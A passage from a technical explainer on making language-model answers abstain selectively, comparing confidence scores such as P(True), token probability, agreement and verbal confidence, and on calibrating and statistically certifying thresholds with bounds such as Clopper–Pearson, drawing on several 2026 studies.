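
Flag A, from the earlier example, released 80 of 100 answers, 62 right and 18 wrong. A builder who wants more coverage can release some of the 20 flagged answers at random. Releasing half of them adds an average of 4 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a total of 90 answers and 24 mistakes. Each extra answer adds 0.6 mistakes on average, so a graph of mistakes against answers released is a straight line from flag A's 80 answers to all 100. A builder who wants fewer mistakes can withhold some unflagged answers at random, but the rest will still be about 77.5% right, so neither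 method improves on flag A's accuracy.

A score can do better than a yes-or-no flag because it also ranks the answers within the flagged and unflagged groups. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) measured a full curve using P(True) as the score for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last column of the table gives the calculated result of using only the 50% point and releasing or withholding further answers at random.

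| Coverage | Error rate with a movable threshold | Error rate with one point and random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 80% | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| 66.6% | 20% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 46.3% | 10% | 12.1% |

A score doesn't beat random mixing at every coverage level, though. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined seven signals that take little compute, including the share of votes for the most common of four answers, into one fitted score for 100 answers, of which 62 were right. The top 50 included 47 right answers, and the top 75 included 53. The third quarter therefore had only 6 right answers, while the bottom quarter had 9. At 75% coverage, releasing the top half and a random half of the rest would have given about 54.5 right answers on average, slightly more than the score's 53. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but a builder should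 still look at the whole curve.

### Six scores from the same model

A builder can get at least six scores from the model that produces the answers, without training anything.

| Score | Procedure | Access | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Ask for a number or label with the answer, or in a second request | Text only | A few tokens or one short call |
| Answer-token probability | Read the probability of the chosen option or of the answer's words | Token probabilities | Almost none |
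| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask if it is correct, and read the probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Agreement | Ask the question several times and count how often the most common answer appears | Text only | One full call per extra run |
| Flag-token probability | Read the probability of "true" in the skip field | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Flag share | Request an answer and a flag several times and count the raised flags | Text only | One full call per extra run |

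Access may determine which confidence score to use, because some commercial models don't expose token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini through a programming interface that gave only the model's decision and its verbal confidence.

For a multiple-choice question, the answer-token probability can be the probability of the chosen option's letter. A longer answer has several tokens, whose probabilities can be multiplied or averaged on a log scale. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and it would keep shrinking as the answer got longer. The log-scale average gives a typical probability per token, here about 0.71. In Phalod's results, the choice between these methods affects how well the score ranks answers. A model that reasons at length may have settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the final tokens can have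 probabilities near 1 even when the answer is wrong.

To calculate P(True), Phalod read the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as the next token. With T and F for these two scores, after combining spelling variants,

P(True) = e^T / (e^T + e^F).

Models can favor one option letter whatever it stands for. In Hu's test, swapping the letters for the two possible decisions reversed the main direction of a model's errors in 4 of 12 cases. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* guards against this by asking for P(True) with the options in both orders and averaging the results.

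Agreement requires some randomness in the model's output, and free-text answers must also be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy, a common variant, measures how widely the answers spread across these groups. The earlier check by Kalai and colleagues used agreement with two runs, asking each question twice and withholding answers that differed. Agreement can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

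### Ten runs of the same flag

When a model's skip flag changes from run to run, several runs give more information than one. Suppose a builder asks a model 100 questions ten times each, with some randomness in the output, and takes the most common answer to each question. Seventy of these answers are right. The table uses made-up numbers and sorts the questions by how many of the ten runs raised the flag.

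| Runs that raised the flag | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Using the flag from one run, the builder would skip about 14 questions on average, and 75% of the released answers would be right. Counting flags over all ten runs gives four thresholds to choose from.

| Skip if the flag was raised in at least | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
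|---|---|---|
| 9 runs | 95% | 72.6% |
| 5 runs | 87% | 75.9% |
| 3 runs | 75% | 80.0% |
| 1 run | 60% | 83.3% |

At about the same coverage as a single run, the count barely improves accuracy. But it lets the builder be much stricter without changing the prompt, which a rarely raised flag otherwise prevents. Because 60 questions share a score of zero, the builder can get below 60% coverage only by withholding answers at random. If a model never raises its flag, as with DeepSeek V3.2 in the personal-records test, repeating the request probably won't help.

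The flag-token probability could provide similar information from one run. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.2 and "false" a probability of 0.8, it will usually write "false", but the builder can still skip every question where "true" gets more than 0.1. Even very low probabilities are usable if they are higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

No published study appears to have tested either the flag-token probability or the flag share as a way to rank answers. Two studies have measured something close to the flag-token probability for other purposes. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability of the abstain option to choose the questions for building their confidence direction in Gemma 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* measured the probability of a "give the answer" option to see whether it responded to a stated threshold. A builder who tries the flag share should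 compare it with agreement, since the same ten runs provide both.

### P(True) against likelihood

Phalod compared P(True) with two scores based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, one averaged and one summed. The tests used five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They covered ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B.

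| | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Challenge** | | | |
| Average likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| P(True) | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| Summed likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | |
| Average likelihood | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| P(True) | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| Summed likelihood | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

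On ARC-Challenge, replacing average likelihood with P(True) cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. Average likelihood is a weak baseline here, though. Its AUROC was 0.555, little better than chance, compared with 0.886 for P(True). Summed likelihood had a lower error rate than P(True) at 80% coverage and required no second call.

Part of that advantage must come from better answers, because summed likelihood also picks the answer, and its choice can differ from the one P(True) judges. P(True) judges the answers picked by average likelihood, which included 39.8 mistakes per 100 questions. Even a perfect selector that skipped 20 of those mistakes would release 19.8. Summed likelihood released only about 18.8, so its answers must have included fewer mistakes before any were skipped. P(True) was better at ranking the answers it had, since the AUROC of summed likelihood on ARC-Challenge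 was 0.753, well below that of P(True). A builder could try picking answers by summed likelihood and ranking them by P(True), but Phalod didn't test that combination.

Summed likelihood also ranked answers better than P(True) on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.667. A model that has learned a misconception may well judge it true again when asked to check its answer, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

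Some of the other models did much worse on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama-1.1B had an AUROC of 0.363, so P(True) was usually higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones, and skipping the answers with the lowest scores would have made the system less accurate. Rewording the checking prompt moved Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. P(True) therefore needs testing on the builder's own questions, with the exact checking prompt the system will use.

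### Confidence in a yes-or-no decision

In Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark for content moderation, a model reads each of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and decides whether to flag it as unsafe. The flag is the model's answer, not a request to skip the item. Skipping an item means sending it to a human reviewer.

The table gives the error rates of six general-purpose models when they decide every item and when they decide only the items where their decision has the highest token probability. The last three columns compare confidence scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is roughly the average error rate across all coverage levels, so lower is better.

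| | Error at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% | Area: token probability | Area: verbal confidence | Area: agreement, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
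| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Confidence-based skipping beat random skipping, which leaves the expected error rate unchanged, for every model. At 50% coverage, it lowered the error rate by 7 to 14 percentage points. This made Qwen2.5-32B fairly reliable, but Llama-3.1-8B still got a third of its most confident decisions wrong. Hu also rescaled the token probabilities to match observed accuracy more closely. This cut the calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original value, but left every error rate in the table unchanged because it didn't change the order of the scores.

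Token probability ranked the errors best for all six models. Agreement did poorly, perhaps because five yes-or-no decisions can split in only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), which leaves many ties. A flag share from five runs would be nearly as coarse, so the flag-token probability may be the more promising of the two untested scores. Hu's results are only indirect evidence for this, because they concern a model's confidence in the decision itself, while a skip flag is a decision about a different answer.

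### The cost of agreement

Agreement among repeated answers can rank answers well when there are more runs and the questions are open. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics. On 842 questions, it compared agreement among ten answers with verbal confidence given as one of five labels, after calibrating both. Agreement had about twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different scores, but took about ten times as much computation.

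*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Cole and colleagues, in which agreement among repeated answers generally beat likelihood, especially on ambiguous questions. But the difference can be small. In a study of models that pass hard problems to a stronger system, Yang and colleagues tested several scores that require no training on Qwen3-4B's mathematics answers. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing solvable and unsolvable problems. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, while the probability of the least likely token in a single answer scored 0.76. Scores computed from the question alone reached at most 0.57. A builder with access to token probabilities should therefore try those from a single finished answer before generating several.

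### Verbal confidence bunches at a few values

Verbal confidence is the easiest graded score to request, but models use very little of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| | Most common value | Share of replies with that value | Share with the top three values | Different values used | AUROC |
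|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

The AUROCs are respectable, but the scores bunch at a few values, which leaves few usable thresholds. Moving GPT-5.2's threshold from just below 95 to just above it removes 42% of all answers. To get a coverage in between, the builder has to randomly choose which of the answers scored 95 to release, which produces a straight line between the two thresholds, as with the yes-or-no flag. Token probabilities, where available, could break these ties.

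Gemini 3.1 Pro has a worse problem, because even the strictest threshold releases every answer scored 100. The paper reports that 79% of these were right, compared with 78% of all its answers, so skipping nearly a third of the questions would raise accuracy by one point. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.79, because if they applied to a single pool of questions, the AUROC could be no higher than about 0.57. A builder should therefore check the accuracy at each common score as well as the AUROC.

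A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better for every model. Dai and Wang measured this with a ratio that compares how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs the task. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 to spread out the high values lowered GPT-5.2's ratio to 0.69, because the models' scores still clustered near the top.

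Small models' scores bunch even more. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A measure based on the token probabilities of a single response separated their right and wrong answers substantially better than the stated percentage did. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Inflation doesn't hurt selection if it keeps the scores in the same order, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also points out. Some replies contained no readable confidence score, so a system needs a rule for those. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the safer rule is to skip the question.

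A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with whether it skips a question. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. When a separate prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where their stated confidence was 90 or higher. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the choice to answer was −0.07, compared with 0.25 when the models picked one of five labels instead of a number. Kumaran and colleagues, who used ten labels, found a closer link between verbal confidence and skipping in larger models. A numerical score therefore may not reproduce the flag's decisions in graded form.

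### A model's own skips against its P(True)

The personal-records test compared skip flags with thresholds on a different system's answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared them within the same models, using the 12 checkpoints and 500 questions described earlier. In one setup, the prompt stated a target, t, and included the "I abstain" line. In the other, the model always answered, and a program released the answer if P(True), fitted to observed accuracy on labelled answers, was above t.

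| | "I abstain" line: coverage | Selective accuracy | P(True) threshold: coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| t = 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| t = 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The models' own decisions again barely changed with the target, while the numbers of right and wrong answers released by the P(True) threshold did change. The difference was largest at t = 0.5, where the P(True) threshold released about 33 right and 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 6 right and 1 wrong for the models' own decisions. The labelled answers came from the same set of questions, which favors P(True).

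But P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which questions to skip. With its threshold set to release as many answers as the models did, its selective accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. The gain at t = 0.5 came mostly from answering more questions. For GPT-4o, the earlier estimate for a sharp threshold on answer-token probabilities suggests that a score may also improve its choice of questions to skip.

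## Setting the threshold and checking what it guarantees

The curves in the studies so far show performance on the questions the testers used. A builder needs to know how a threshold will perform on new questions. To estimate that, the builder needs labelled questions and must take some care about how often to reuse them.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect questions from the real workload. For each one, record a forced answer and a confidence score, and label the answer right or wrong.
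2. Divide the questions at random into three parts, keeping questions about the same person or document together.
3. On the first part, fit a calibration that converts scores into probabilities.
4. On the second part, choose the threshold.
5. Freeze the whole system, run it once on the third part, and check that coverage and selective risk are close to what step 4 predicted.

If a language model labels the answers, its mistakes affect every figure computed from those labels. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) makes the grader selective too, so it judges an answer only if its own uncertainty is below a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that an upper bound on the grader's error rate stays under a set limit. People could then label the answers it skips.

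### Fitting a calibration

Logistic calibration fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

Here s is the score, commonly set to s = ln(c / (1 − c)) for a stated confidence c. The fitting program picks the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose it finds a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 for an overconfident model. A stated 95% then becomes 73%, and a stated 99% becomes 86%. A builder who wants each answer to be at least 75% likely to be right would withhold any answer with a stated confidence below about 96%.

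Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate, repeating until no such pair remains. For example, if four groups of 20 answers, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% right, the algorithm merges the middle two into one group at 65%.

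The logistic curve needs fewer labels, but it fits badly if the true relationship has another shape. The isotonic method can fit any rising shape, but with few labels it also fits chance variation. It also merges examples into groups with tied scores, which leaves fewer usable thresholds.

Neither method reorders the answers, so a builder who has a single score and only wants to limit the error rate or fix the coverage can skip step 3 and set the threshold on the raw score. Fitting is more useful for combining several scores into one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* does this with a logistic regression on two scores, the uncertainty of the model's output and a trained probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. It fits the regression on one part of the data and picks the threshold on another.

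### Choosing by cost, error rate or coverage

The table uses a made-up set of 500 labelled answers with calibrated scores. Each row gives the number of answers that a threshold would release. The text below explains the last column.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.94 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
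| 0.85 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| None | 500 | 85 | 17.0% | 21.3% |

A builder who knows how bad a mistake is can set the threshold from the earlier scoring rule. A penalty of 9 points gives a threshold of 0.9, and the builder doesn't need to search for one as long as the calibration is good.

A builder may instead have a maximum error rate, say 10%, and want to release as many answers as possible. The observed rates would put the threshold at 0.70. This is much lower than the cost rule's 0.9, although both seem to require 90% accuracy. The error limit applies to the average of all released answers, so answers that are very likely to be right offset ones that are much less likely to be. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 releases another 100 answers, of which only 79 are right. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, releasing them lowers the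 score by 110 points. An error limit suits a builder who has to meet a contract or a regulation, but the cost rule is better when the penalty for a wrong answer is known.

A minimum coverage makes sense when human reviewers can take only a limited number of questions. If they can take 20% of them, the threshold is again 0.70. Coverage depends only on the scores, so the builder can find this threshold from unlabelled questions and needs labels only to measure the resulting error rate.

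Some builders need both a limit on errors and a minimum coverage. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) requires both, and says earlier methods maximize or report coverage but don't guarantee it together with selective risk. Coverage is a proportion, like the error rate, so a sample can support a lower bound on it. If a system releases 300 of 500 answers, its long-run coverage is at least about 56%, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing both limits together takes a little more data, because the two guarantees have to share the 5% chance of being wrong.

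### The smallest case: 59 answers without a mistake

An observed error rate can be low by luck. If a system's true error rate is 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n released answers is 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59. So if a builder fixes one threshold in advance and finds no errors in 59 released answers, the result supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, because a system with a true rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

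Every mistake raises the number of answers the builder needs.

| Mistakes found | Released answers needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 |

A 1% limit requires 299 released answers with no mistakes. These counts exclude withheld answers, so at 60% coverage the builder has to label about 98 questions to get 59 released answers.

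The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any result. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which the observed number of mistakes, or fewer, would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Hoeffding's bound is easier to calculate:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, such as 0.05. Hoeffding's bound is simple, but even with no mistakes it needs 600 released answers to support a 5% error limit, about ten times as many as Clopper–Pearson.

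### Certifying the best of many thresholds

A builder who tries many thresholds and keeps the most generous one that passes has given luck several chances. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, present a method called CIC that corrects for this. Before looking at any labels, the builder fixes a list of K thresholds, a limit α and an accepted chance of failure δ. CIC then works as follows:

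1. For each threshold, count the released answers and the mistakes among them.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate, using δ/K in place of δ.
3. Keep the thresholds whose bound is at most α, and deploy the one that releases the most answers.
4. If no threshold qualifies, report that the limit is unattainable.

In the example of 500 answers, K is 5 and δ is 0.05, so each bound (last column of the table) has a 1% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one of the five is too low is at most 5%, so it is safe to choose among them after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, CIC chooses a threshold of 0.85 and releases 60% of the answers. The observed error rates alone would have allowed a threshold of 0.70, which releases 80%. No threshold has a bound low enough to meet a 5% limit, although the top 200 answers had an error rate of only 2.5%.

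The number of released answers needed grows slowly with the number of thresholds tried. With no mistakes and a 5% limit, it rises from 59 for one threshold to 104 for ten and 149 for a hundred.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on TriviaQA, ranking answers by semantic entropy over ten responses. They divided the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives Clopper–Pearson results for three models.

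| | Error rate with no skips | Coverage at a 10% limit | Coverage at a 5% limit | Splits with no threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 23.8% | 34 of 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 99 of 100 |

With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models had no valid threshold at 5% in any split.

These experiments don't quite follow the method the paper proves correct. The printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and drops the division by K. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing. That procedure allows the full δ at each threshold only if the search stops at the first failure. Their algorithm continues past failures, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A builder should use the version with δ/K.

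*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does require the search to stop. It starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it only while the bound stays under the limit. The search can end at an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one it meets, and the chance of that is at most δ. But if the strictest threshold releases only one answer, the bound is 95% even when that answer is right, and the search ends immediately. The builder therefore has to choose, in advance, a starting threshold that releases a reasonable number of answers.

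Zong and colleagues tried both kinds of correction on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, using about 2,850 PopQA questions for calibration, 101 thresholds and three of their prompts. They released answers based only on the threshold, even where the model had said "I don't know". A 20% limit allowed 16% to 25% coverage, depending on the prompt, and a 30% limit allowed about 43%. No threshold could be certified at a 10% limit with any prompt. They attribute this to the size of the calibration set and the correction. The model's most confident answers may also be wrong too often, since even the strictest certified thresholds had error rates of 13% to 17% on the remaining questions.

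Their other correction ran ten searches from ten starting points, each with a tenth of δ. At the 20% limit, it raised coverage from 19.7% to 23.2% for one prompt and from 25.2% to 27.0% for another, but certified nothing for the full I-CALM prompt. The builder should pick one correction before seeing the results, because trying both and keeping the better one adds a choice that neither correction accounts for.

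A builder can also avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one part of the data and calculating the bound for that threshold alone on another, an option described in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Step 5 of the procedure does this if the builder calculates an upper bound there as well as an observed rate.

### Which error rate the guarantee limits

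A 5% error guarantee can mean two different things. It can limit the chance that a question is answered and the answer is wrong, or it can limit the error rate among answered questions. With Flag A, from the first example, the model answered 80 of 100 questions and got 18 of them wrong, so the first rate is 18% and the second is 22.5%. A system that answers only 10 questions in 100 and gets 5 of them wrong satisfies a 5% limit of the first kind, even though half of its answers are wrong.

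The first kind is easier to guarantee, because a stricter threshold never increases the number of wrong answers released. It can, however, raise the error rate among answered questions if it removes mostly correct answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) handles this with a running score. If the limit on the error rate is α, each wrong answer released adds 1 − α to the score and each right one subtracts α. The error rate is within the limit exactly when the total is zero or less. At a 10% limit, for example, nine right answers offset one wrong one.

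In the example of 500 answers, the threshold of 0.70 gives 36 × 0.9 − 364 × 0.1 = −4. This is low enough to pass even with Lin and Dong's small safety margin, so their method would release 80% of the answers, compared with 60% for CIC. But their guarantee is weaker than CIC's because it holds only as the calibration set becomes very large and offers no 95% assurance for the builder's particular set. *LEC* (2025), which introduced this way of writing the limit, also controls the ratio of expected mistakes to expected released answers.

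With a 15% error limit, average error rates in Lin and Dong's tests were 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a medical exam set. Coverage was about 6 and 7 points higher, respectively, than with Hoeffding's bound. But Hoeffding's bound is a weak baseline. In Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA results, just replacing it with Clopper–Pearson raised coverage at the 10% limit by 3 to 14 points.

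All these methods count mistakes without weighting them by severity, though a 2% error rate may be acceptable for misspelled names and unacceptable for drug doses. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) acknowledge this limitation of their own certificates in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*.

### Test results above a certified limit

A guarantee with 95% confidence applies to the long-run error rate. The error rate in any one test can still exceed the limit by chance, and in published experiments it often does. When Wang, Duan and colleagues compared Hoeffding's bound with Clopper–Pearson, they scored a trial as zero if its test error exceeded the limit. For one model at a 25% limit, Hoeffding's bound scored 0.13 higher on the share of right answers released. Hoeffding's bound is looser, so it can't release more answers from the same data. The Clopper–Pearson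 version must therefore have exceeded the limit in at least 13% of the trials.

Salem and colleagues saw the same thing on ARC-Challenge. With a 10% limit and 95% confidence, a single overall threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 trials. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size for one threshold fixed in advance. More likely causes are that they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for that number, and that they tested the result on another 586 questions from the same pool. When the calibration half of the pool happens to contain few mistakes, the test half has to contain more.

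A builder who must pass an audit on a few hundred questions should therefore calibrate to a stricter limit than the auditor's.

### Groups that an overall guarantee hides

Suppose a support system releases 900 answers about billing, 3% of them wrong, and 100 about medication, 30% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 5.7%, which would satisfy a 6% limit despite the high error rate on medication questions. If medication questions grow to 40% of the answers released, the overall rate rises to 13.8%, even though the system hasn't changed.

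Salem and colleagues tested this kind of change by calibrating on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The table shows how often the error rate among answered test questions went over the 10% limit.

| | One overall threshold | A separate threshold for each difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
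| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

They had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence score, which might have produced the failure artificially. When they defined it by a different model's score, the overall threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

To guarantee every group at once, the builder has to divide δ by the number of groups, for the same reason as with many thresholds. With five groups and a 5% limit, each group needs at least 90 released answers without a mistake. Salem and colleagues' method, HG-CRC, arranges the groups in a tree so that small ones aren't left without a threshold. It first checks a question against the threshold of its narrowest group. If the question fails, or the group had too few labels, it can still pass the threshold of a broader group. The questions that reach the broader group are harder than average,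 so the method calibrates that threshold only on questions left unanswered in the narrower groups.

This protection reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. Neither model exceeded the 10% error limit in any trial, but their average error rates were only around 2%, so many of the withheld answers could have been released safely. Builders should reserve separate guarantees for groups where a high error rate would do particular harm.

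### Changes that invalidate a threshold

Every guarantee here assumes the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same workload. It also covers only the exact system the builder tested, including the prompt, model and rule for comparing answers.

A threshold set with one prompt may not keep errors within the limit with another. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Wording the original prompt more formally changed almost nothing. The builder can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, so they need new labelled answers for each one.

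Recalibrating for a new kind of question doesn't take many labels. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, 25 labelled questions were too few to certify anything at the 10% limit, because certification takes at least 29 even when every answer is correct. Average coverage was 27.7% with 50 questions, 55.9% with 100, and 70.4% with 500.

Random labelling errors mostly reduce coverage. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels cut Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% cut it to 8.5%. Most released answers are right, so random flips mark more right answers as wrong than wrong answers as right. A lenient grader is more dangerous because it marks wrong answers as right, which makes the bound too low.

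### A threshold tested with missing video frames

The input can also get worse while the questions stay the same. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video and stated a confidence with its answer. It also filled in an abstain flag, which Ortiz recorded but did not use. Releasing only answers with a confidence of at least 0.71 cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at 63.7% coverage.

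Ortiz then repeated the questions with 6 frames. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence.

| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Coverage at 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The figures support a milder conclusion. Ortiz expected confidence to shrink in proportion to the frames, but removing two-thirds of the frames raised the error rate by only 3.8 percentage points, and average confidence fell by almost as much. The threshold kept the error rate among released answers the same and released fewer answers, which is what a builder would want. Ortiz's main example of overconfidence is a wrong answer about two dogs, which the model gave with a confidence of 0.70. The threshold of 0.71 would have withheld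 it.

Token probabilities, collected with a separate prompt, changed less. When the model saw only frames from the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. A threshold on that probability would be riskier with incomplete videos.

The test was also too small to certify an error rate near 9%. Of the 191 answers that passed the threshold, 18 were wrong, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 13.7% even before correcting for the 25 thresholds Ortiz tried. With 6 frames, 161 answers passed, so a rise of a few points in the error rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

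### Certifying a skip flag

The same bound works for a skip flag. The builder counts the answers the model didn't flag and the mistakes among them. There is only one rule to test, so no correction is necessary, and 59 unflagged answers without a mistake support a 5% limit on the error rate, as they do for a preset threshold. Flag A released 80 answers with 18 mistakes, which supports a limit of about 31.5%.

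If that isn't good enough, the builder has nothing to adjust. In the personal-records test, GPT-5.4 released about 8,000 answers, and about 30% of them were wrong. With so many answers, the bound would be only about a point above that, or somewhat more because the questions came in groups of 18 about the same person. More labels would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the error rate closer to 10%. For a model that never raises its flag, such as DeepSeek V3.2 in that test, the bound applies to its ordinary accuracy.

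A builder can reword the request and test again, but each wording is a new selector. To pick the best of 20 wordings on the same labelled questions, the builder must divide δ by 20, which raises the smallest case from 59 answers to 117. Choosing a wording on the development questions and certifying only that one on the test questions avoids this correction. The builder still can't know before testing whether any wording will meet the limit. A threshold on the flag share or the flag-token probability is adjustable, and the builder can certify it like any other threshold.

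## Training the model, or a separate checker, to decide when to abstain

A builder who can train models can also train the answering model to skip the questions it would get wrong. Alternatively, they can leave that model unchanged and train a checker, which reads each question with its proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Terven and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-14B and got the best results from the checker.

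### One model, several selectors

The main test used 2,000 TriviaQA questions at two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85. The model answered from memory, without extended reasoning. A program marked an answer right only if it matched an accepted answer, ignoring small differences in formatting.

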